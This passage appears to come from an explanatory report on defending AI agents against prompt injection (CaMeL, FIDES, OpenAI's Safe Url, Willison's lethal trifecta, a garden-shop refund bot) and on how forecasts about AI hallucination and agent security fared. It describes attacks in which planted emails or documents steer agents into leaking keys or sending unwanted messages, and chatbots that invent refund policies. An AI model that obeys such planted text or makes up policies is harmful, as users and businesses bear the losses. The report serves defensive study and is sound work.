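The low attack counts are weaker evidence for CaMeL than they seem, because AgentDojo uses a fixed list of attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL on a version of the benchmark with several cooperating agents. The better argument for CaMeL is that its separation should also hold against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

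CaMeL seems to reduce task success less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it on another test, in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. Task success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers set no rules about data, so a company that needed such rules would see a larger drop.

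### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) names this as one of three gaps, along with manipulated output and indirect leaks of information. Trusting the user is reasonable for an office assistant, but the user of a shop's chatbot is a customer, like Chris Bakke, who got a dealership's chatbot to agree to sell him a Tahoe for one dollar. A shop can't let a customer's message determine the chatbot's plan, so it has to decide in advance which actions the chatbot may take.

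The second model can also make mistakes. If a user asks for a summary of her email, a dishonest message may distort the summary, and CaMeL will deliver it because the plan was to send her a summary.

The protection also doesn't automatically extend to a group of agents. If one agent's request to another includes text it has read, the second agent may treat a stranger's text as its user's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that applying CaMeL to each agent individually reduced successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. When they made the agents pass instructions and data separately, no attacks succeeded, but the number of completed tasks fell slightly further.

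Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way. The planning model doesn't receive the screen's contents, so its plan has to cover everything that might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) needed programs with about 40 branches on average, compared with about four on AgentDojo. Their agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Misleading content on the screen could still send the agent down the wrong branch of its plan, so the researchers recommend further checks.

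### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design for agents that plan one step at a time. Every piece of data has one label showing whether its source is trusted and another showing who may read it. If the agent combines two documents, the result is trusted only if both documents were, and only people who may read both may read it.

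When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text and gives the planning model only a name for it. The planning model can either query a second model about the text or open the text itself. Once it opens the text, its decisions count as untrusted, and FIDES's rules block consequential actions such as payments.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody attacked.

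| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 |
| FIDES with rules | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 |

Excluding cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without rules, and none succeeded against either agent with rules. Weighted by the number of tasks, the completion rates come to about 82% without rules, 41% with rules, and 52% with rules and the untrusted text hidden. Hiding the text therefore recovered about a quarter of the drop in task completion caused by the rules.

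Switching to a better model, OpenAI's o1, raised the share of travel tasks that FIDES completed from 41% to 68%. But many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent. Better models won't remove that conflict, but having a person approve the payment can.

FIDES can also restrict the second model to a yes-or-no answer, for instance on whether an email contains a meeting request. A stranger's text might make the answer wrong, but a yes or no couldn't carry a new instruction. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the AgentDojo test because few of the tasks needed it.

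### OpenAI's guidance and Willison's rule

OpenAI's March 2026 guidance treats prompt injection as social engineering, in which a swindler wins trust with a plausible story. One attack that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025 worked in half of the tests. A filter would have to detect that such a message is a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore recommends asking what controls a human employee would have in the same position.

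OpenAI says an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent, which it calls a source, and an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, which it calls a sink. Safe Url, a safeguard for one such sink, is meant to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and looks for another way to do the job. OpenAI says the model had already refused in most cases it knows of, but its guidance includes no figures for how often Safe Url misses a leak or interrupts harmless work.

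Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives users a simpler rule, which is never to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out in one agent. If the garden shop's agent reads both customers' files and suppliers' web pages, it should not be able to contact anyone outside the shop. Willison distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because attackers can keep trying.

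The rule is hard to follow, since an ordinary email assistant has all three. It also covers only data theft, so an agent that can't send anything out could still grant an undeserved refund.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes a broader rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper argues that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees, and it recommends agents with narrower jobs.

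### A refund bot for the garden shop

Refunds are a suitably narrow job. Suppose the garden shop rebuilds its chatbot like this:

1. The customer logs in and describes her problem. The model turns her message into a form with an order number, an item and a reason, but no field for an amount.
2. The shop's software checks that the order is hers, that she bought the item within the last 30 days and that she hasn't already had a refund for it.
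3. The software looks up what she paid in the order database and refunds that amount.
4. If the model proposes a discount on a new order, the software rejects anything above 10%.
5. Any other request, such as one about shears that broke after six weeks, goes to an employee, who sees the order record and the customer's own words.

The model still makes mistakes, but they have different consequences:

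| What goes wrong | What happens |
|---|---|
| A customer persuades the model that her $40 rake cost $400 | The software refunds $40 |
| A customer talks the model into 80% off | The checkout rejects the discount |
| The model requests a refund on somebody else's order | The software refuses |
| A customer lies about a rake she bought last week | The shop loses $40 |
| The model tells a customer that she has 90 days to return a rake | She reads a false statement |

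The shop can now calculate its largest loss from discounts without knowing how easily customers can fool the model. If 500 customers a month try for a discount on $40 orders and all succeed, the shop gives away $4 per order, or $2,000 a month. A percentage limit also protects expensive goods, unlike the flat 50-cent minimum price on the vending machine in OpenAI's office.

The software misses the 90-day error because it checks payments, and the harm here comes from what the model tells the customer. The same is true if the model promises 80% off and the checkout then refuses the discount. The shop has prevented an unauthorised payment, but it may still have to compensate a customer who relied on what the model said, as Air Canada did.

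Displaying the written policy would help, but the model might contradict it in its next sentence. A stricter design would limit the model to choosing among replies that employees had written. The model then couldn't invent a policy, but it might pick the wrong reply, and customers with unusual questions would get less help.

### Delay, expense and tired approvers

These designs use more computing than an ordinary agent because they call extra models and write longer plans. In the *AgentSys* re-run, CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 million for two rival designs. Tokens take time to generate, so the token count is also a rough guide to delay. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that calls to a second model slow FIDES down and that they hadn't tried to make it efficient.

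Cheaper designs exist, but they still make systems less useful. *CapLite* (2026) tests a rival to CaMeL on small models and reports that the rival completed as many tasks as CaMeL at less than a fifth of the cost. The rival stopped every attack, while CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935. Both completed only about 29% of tasks under attack. Three less strict designs completed 35% to 41% but let through 214 to 676 attacks.

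A company can recover some of the lost tasks by asking a person to approve actions that break a rule. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts the approvals this takes. With the model o4-mini, FIDES completed 75.7% of AgentDojo's tasks but needed an average of 36.8 approvals per benchmark run. A successor that plans with the rules in mind completed 73.2% with 19.2 approvals. If AgentDojo were typical of office work, someone who gave an agent 20 tasks a day would get about eight approval requests a day with FIDES and four with its successor.

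People who get many such requests tend to stop reading them. Willison worries about this with CaMeL, and points out that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. The refund bot has the same weakness at its last step, where an employee who has approved the last 50 exceptions may not look closely at the next one. Willison also doubts that ordinary users can write and maintain good security rules, because he finds it hard himself.

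Some products now ask users for approval less often. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its programming agent, on three of its paid plans in 2026. In this mode, the agent carries out most actions without asking. This reduces users' fatigue from repeated approval requests, but it relies more on automatic checks.

### Use in real products

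There is little evidence of how widely companies use these designs. OpenAI says it applies Safe Url to ChatGPT, to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research. It runs applications made in ChatGPT in a closed environment that asks the user to approve unexpected communication. So at least one very large provider limits what a manipulated model can do, although these measures are much less strict than CaMeL's separation of planning from reading.

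Other companies have added limits after something went wrong. By June 2025 Willison had listed more than a dozen products from which researchers had found ways to steal data, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave rather than by making the model harder to fool. BMW Toronto similarly left buy-back offers to its employees.

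CaMeL was still an academic prototype in May 2025, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, and the later studies tested it on benchmarks, not with paying customers. Simple limits are probably much more common, because a shop can give its chatbot the same refund cap that its payment software already applies to staff.

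## Predictions by companies and critics, and how they turned out

In June 2023, the heads of two AI companies predicted that hallucinations would largely stop being a problem within about two years. Critics replied that nobody could fix them. Enough time has passed to check these predictions and some later ones. The fairest test is whether each came true by its stated date, although many had no date.

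### Hallucinations by 2025

Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection AI, wrote on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". According to Crovitz, in *AI gets accurate*, Gary Marcus offered to bet Suleyman $25,000 that he was wrong. Marcus then reported that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time.

With that allowance, the result depends on the test. On OpenAI's test of facts about people, o1 hallucinated on 16% of questions, which would pass, but in April 2025 its successor o3 hallucinated on 33%. Journalists who audited AI assistants that year found major accuracy problems in 20% of news answers. When models only had to summarise a document, the best one hallucinated less than 2% of the time by May 2026. Suleyman doesn't seem to have named a test, so he could have picked one that models passed. But if one answer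 in five has an error, hallucinations haven't been "largely eliminated" in any ordinary sense, and by that standard he was wrong.

Sam Altman made his forecast at a university in Delhi, after a professor asked him about recipes with invented ingredients. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will…*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI would get the hallucination problem "to a much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years, and that by then "we won't still talk about these". Basheer (2023), in *"We Will Fix the Hallucination Problem," Says Sam Altman*, reports a stronger claim, that Altman promised a fix, perhaps within a year or two. O'Brien's quotation is longer and probably more reliable.

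The two years in Altman's prediction ended in June 2025, and people, including Altman, were still talking about hallucinations. According to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman makes shocking claims, asks users not to trust…* (2025), he said that AI hallucinates and "should be the tech that you don't trust that much".

The first half of Altman's forecast is harder to score because he gave no number for "much better", but it seems to have come true later than he predicted. It was doubtful at the deadline, when o3 had just done worse than o1. By late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to only 5% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, a hard factual test. A year earlier, GPT-5 had got 49% wrong on an easier version.

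Others later made the same mistake. Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* appeared in April 2024, and the predicted year ended in April 2025, the month OpenAI reported o3's results. In early 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, went further and falsely claimed that generative AI was "no longer hallucinating", as The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* reports.

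Crovitz, co-chief executive of NewsGuard, made a more modest forecast that models would begin to stop making things up in 2024. He reasoned that AI companies sell to businesses and governments that insist on accuracy, whereas social media companies earn money from attention whether or not a post is true. NewsGuard licenses its data to Microsoft to improve accuracy, so he had a commercial reason for optimism.

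Tests by Crovitz's company, NewsGuard, had mixed results. In 2023, chatbots spread 80% to 98% of the false claims NewsGuard tried. In August 2024 the rate was 18%, though the two tests may not be comparable, and a year later it was 35%. The incentive Crovitz described is real, but developers were also grading their models on tests that reward guessing.

### Comparisons with people and with future models

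In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he suspected that current models "probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways", though he added that this depended on how you measure hallucination. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) cites internal tests in which Claude 3.5 beat people on factual quizzes.

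A quiz is a poor test of Amodei's claim, because a model can score higher just by knowing more. A better test would put the same questions to people and models, let both answer "I don't know", and count the confident wrong answers. A typical shop assistant would know far less about medicine than Claude, but would probably admit not knowing more often. Without such a comparison, the claim is plausible but unproven. Amodei's remark about surprising errors may matter more to a shop. A manager can guess that a new employee might confuse two return periods, but she is less likely to check for a policy that nobody wrote, like the one Cursor's support bot invented.

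Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about working with AI, advises people to "assume this is the worst AI you will ever use" because much is still being built (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2024). The best models have since kept improving on most tests, so his forecast has held up for the best available AI.

Mollick's principle is less reliable as a forecast about the product a customer uses. Sora 2's score on a physics test fell by more than half within about two months of its release. Mollick complained, in a remark Willison quotes, that people who asked GPT-5 a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, even within one conversation, unless they paid to choose the model. His principle also doesn't predict how much better the next system will be, which a shop needs to know before it lets a chatbot issue refunds.

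In November 2025, Mollick wrote that the human's job was moving from fixing AI's mistakes to directing its work, though he said Gemini 3 still needed a manager to check it. The checking was necessary because Gemini 3 Pro usually produced a guess when it couldn't answer correctly.

### What the critics predicted

The linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien in 2023 that hallucination "isn't fixable" because language models only ever produce likely sequences of words. Taken literally, her claim has held up so far, since every model still hallucinates. But almost any complicated technology would count as unfixable if fixing it meant eliminating every error.

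She also predicted that even if developers made models right more often, the remaining errors would probably be in obscure places where readers are less likely to notice them. Later tests fit this fairly well, since web search made invented references much rarer but left many claims that the cited source didn't support. Those claims are harder to notice because a reader has to read the source to check them, rather than just click the link to see whether it exists.

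A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who appears to be Marcus writes that his main claim in 2022 was that adding training data alone would not solve hallucinations or reasoning. In February 2025, Marcus argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had also failed to produce AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, after roughly half a trillion dollars of investment.

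Marcus is probably right about hallucinations, although developers change so many things at once that nobody has isolated the effect of scaling. Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed less often than Gemini 3 Pro but did not answer more questions correctly, which suggests that Google changed how it trained the model to respond instead of just adding data. That result supports Marcus's claim about scaling, but the claim is a weak basis for expecting products to stay unreliable, because developers also use other methods.

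In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) responded to a demonstration in which instructions hidden in a document got ChatGPT to search a victim's files for access keys and send them out. He wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" and that nobody knew how to defend against them.

He has been right about agents that rely on the model's own judgement. According to manveerc's *The Prompt Injection Problem*, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that automated attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 operating a computer worked 8% of the time on the first attempt and 50% of the time with unlimited attempts, even with every safeguard on. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model in Google's test, still failed in 34 of 100 scenarios.

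But Schneier went too far in saying that nobody knew how to defend against such attacks, because CaMeL already existed as a prototype. In October 2025, he and Barath Raghavan dismissed using separate models on the grounds that it doubles the attack surface (quoted in Willison, 2025). CaMeL's two models stopped nearly all the attacks in later tests, but most of those attacks were fixed in advance, and the agents finished fewer tasks. Schneier could therefore still reasonably doubt that a useful, general-purpose agent can be secure. In the same Anthropic results, attacks on Sonnet 4.6 never worked in coding environments, so the same model can be easy to manipulate in one job and hard in another.

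### Why OpenAI said it would never fully solve the problem

On 22 December 2025, OpenAI announced a security update for the agent in its Atlas browser. It compared prompt injection to scams and wrote that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but said it expected to keep reducing the real-world risk.

These two statements are compatible. OpenAI can't guarantee that its agent will resist all planted text, because the agent may encounter such text on any page or in any email, and attackers keep adapting. But the company can make successful attacks harder to find and more expensive. The automated attacker behind this update could test attacks in simulation, as could GPT-Red, which OpenAI described the following July. It could also read the target's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see, and it found methods that OpenAI's human testers had missed. In one demonstration, a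 planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to her chief executive when she had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks it had found.

This could lower the risk without solving the problem. Suppose each attempt to trick the garden shop's chatbot into a $40 refund costs a swindler ten cents. If 2% of attempts work, he spends $5 on average for each refund and makes a profit. If 0.1% work, each refund would cost him $100 on average, so he gives up. Someone who expects to sell customers' files for $10,000 would carry on at either rate.

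OpenAI also had practical reasons to be frank. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas…* that several researchers publicly manipulated the Atlas agent soon after its launch in October. If OpenAI had promised a complete fix, the next demonstration might have proved it wrong. The admission is easier to believe because it makes the product look worse, though it also means nobody can accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise if a later attack succeeds. It also gives users a reason to follow OpenAI's advice to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when possible and to give it narrow instructions.

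OpenAI gave no number or date for the fall in risk it predicted. Its later models have resisted attacks much better in its own tests, but the risk in actual use also depends on how many people let agents handle their email and money. If use grows faster than resistance, total losses can rise even as the models improve. OpenAI is in the best position to measure this, and it could publish how many successful attacks it finds per million agent sessions.

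### The slow work of making products reliable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, don't clearly side with either the companies or the critics. They argue in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good* (2024) that a capable model isn't yet a product, and that companies still have to deal with cost, reliability, privacy, security and the user interface. On this view, many failures come from companies releasing models before doing that work.

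They later helped test one part of the argument. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents based on 14 models released over 18 months on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. They repeated each task five times, reworded the instructions, caused faults in the agents' tools and asked the agents how confident they were.

Accuracy rose substantially over the 18 months, but reliability only modestly. Most agents still performed well when a tool crashed but did much worse when someone reworded the request. On one of the two sets of tasks, most models' stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Newer models broke fewer rules, though incorrect charges remained common. An early version of the paper miscalculated one measure of consistency, so its consistency scores should be read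 with some caution.

In *New Paper*, a February 2026 post about the results, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan predict that poor reliability will hold back the use of agents unless developers work on reliability separately. They think unsupervised agents in high-stakes work need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time, and that current agents aren't on course to reach this. At the garden shop, which has 50,000 conversations a month, 99.9% would mean 50 failures a month and 99.999% would mean one every two months.

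They also explain how they could be wrong. If reliability kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100% in about three years. They doubt this because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before. If each cut took two years, for example, an agent that is 90% reliable now would need four years to reach 99.9% and eight to reach 99.999%.

Their prediction has held so far, but less than a year has passed. The best agent fails 0.9% of tasks on a telecom test, nine times as many as their lower threshold allows, and about half the tasks on a banking test. But GPT-6.2 Astra's consistent results in data analysis suggest that the gap between accuracy and consistency may be closing. The word "unless" also makes the prediction hard to disprove, because if agents did become reliable, the forecasters could say that developers had finally worked on reliability.

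### Scoring both sides

| Statement | What would count as success | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, 2023: hallucinations largely eliminated by 2025 | Errors rare on ordinary questions | Wrong |
| Altman, 2023: much better within two years, and no longer discussed | Clearly fewer errors and little public concern by June 2025 | Late on the first part, wrong on the second |
| Mollick, 2024: today's AI is the worst you will use | The best systems keep improving | Right so far |
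| Amodei, 2025: models probably hallucinate less than people | Fewer confident errors on the same questions | Not shown |
| Bender, 2023: hallucination isn't fixable | Errors continue, in places harder to notice | Right so far |
| Marcus, 2022: more data alone won't solve it | Hallucinations continue unless developers also change their methods | Probably right |
| Schneier, 2025: no agent is secure | Every agent fails against a capable attacker | Right for agents that rely on the model's judgement |
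| OpenAI, 2025: never fully solved, but falling risk | Some attacks still work, and losses per user fall | Right so far on the first part, unknown on the second |
| Rabanser and colleagues, 2026: reliability will lag | High-stakes agents stay below 99.9% | Right so far |

The critics have the better record, partly because they made easier predictions. A single hallucination is enough to prove Bender right, and she set no deadline. Suleyman and Altman took more risk by setting deadlines. One critic, the commenter Vitor, lost a bet on image generators that named specific tasks and a date.

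Some forecasts with clearer terms are still open. Marcus expects failures in image models to be easy to find at the end of 2027. The play-money market *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to make egregious errors?* lets traders bet on whether he could find three questions that any teenager could answer but a leading chatbot gets wrong at least half the time. In October 2025, traders put the chance at 43%. The market is a good test of the claim that errors will last, because its terms rule out bizarre tricks.

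Marcus also has a bet ending in 2027 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI. Brundage wins $2,000 for charity if AI can do eight of ten very hard tasks, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and otherwise pays $20,000. At those odds, he has to be about 91% confident for the bet to make sense. The bet has less bearing on shop chatbots, because a model could write such a book and still misstate a returns policy.

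Developers' statements from the second half of 2026 are close to OpenAI's position in December 2025. In July, after large gains, OpenAI's researchers still called robustness far from solved, and in November Google's researchers advised companies not to rely on hardening the model alone. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in August that agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research, which is consistent with their earlier caution. Altman's tone has changed more since 2023, but his opinion may not have, because in Delhi that year he joked that he trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anyone else on Earth did.

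### Disagreements about facts and about tolerable errors

Some of these disputes are about facts that better evidence could settle, including the one over Amodei's comparison with people. Another is whether general progress will make agents reliable or each weakness will need its own slow repair, which Rabanser and colleagues regard as the big open question. OpenAI also disagrees with Schneier and Raghavan about whether defenders can stay ahead. OpenAI expects its computing power and inside knowledge to give it the advantage, while they think each proposed fix gives attackers new ways in.

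Suleyman and Marcus, by contrast, may have agreed on the error rate and disagreed about whether it was acceptable. If Marcus reported the terms correctly, Suleyman thought a 20% error rate would count as success, and Marcus thought it unacceptable for news or medical information. At that rate, the garden shop would give 1,000 wrong answers a month to 5,000 questions about returns. But the president of Jasper, whose AI helps marketing firms write pitches, told O'Brien that hallucinations were "an added bonus" because they gave customers ideas. According to ITPro's *OpenAI's Sam Altman*, Altman argued similarly in 2023 that a model that answered only when it was completely sure would lose the magic people like.

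The reaction to OpenAI's statement was mostly this second kind of dispute. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted by Nolan, agreed that prompt injection would remain a long-term problem. Unlike OpenAI, he doubted that a browser agent was worth the risk for everyday users yet. Another attack test might change his estimate of the risk, but it couldn't measure how much a user values having an agent answer her email.
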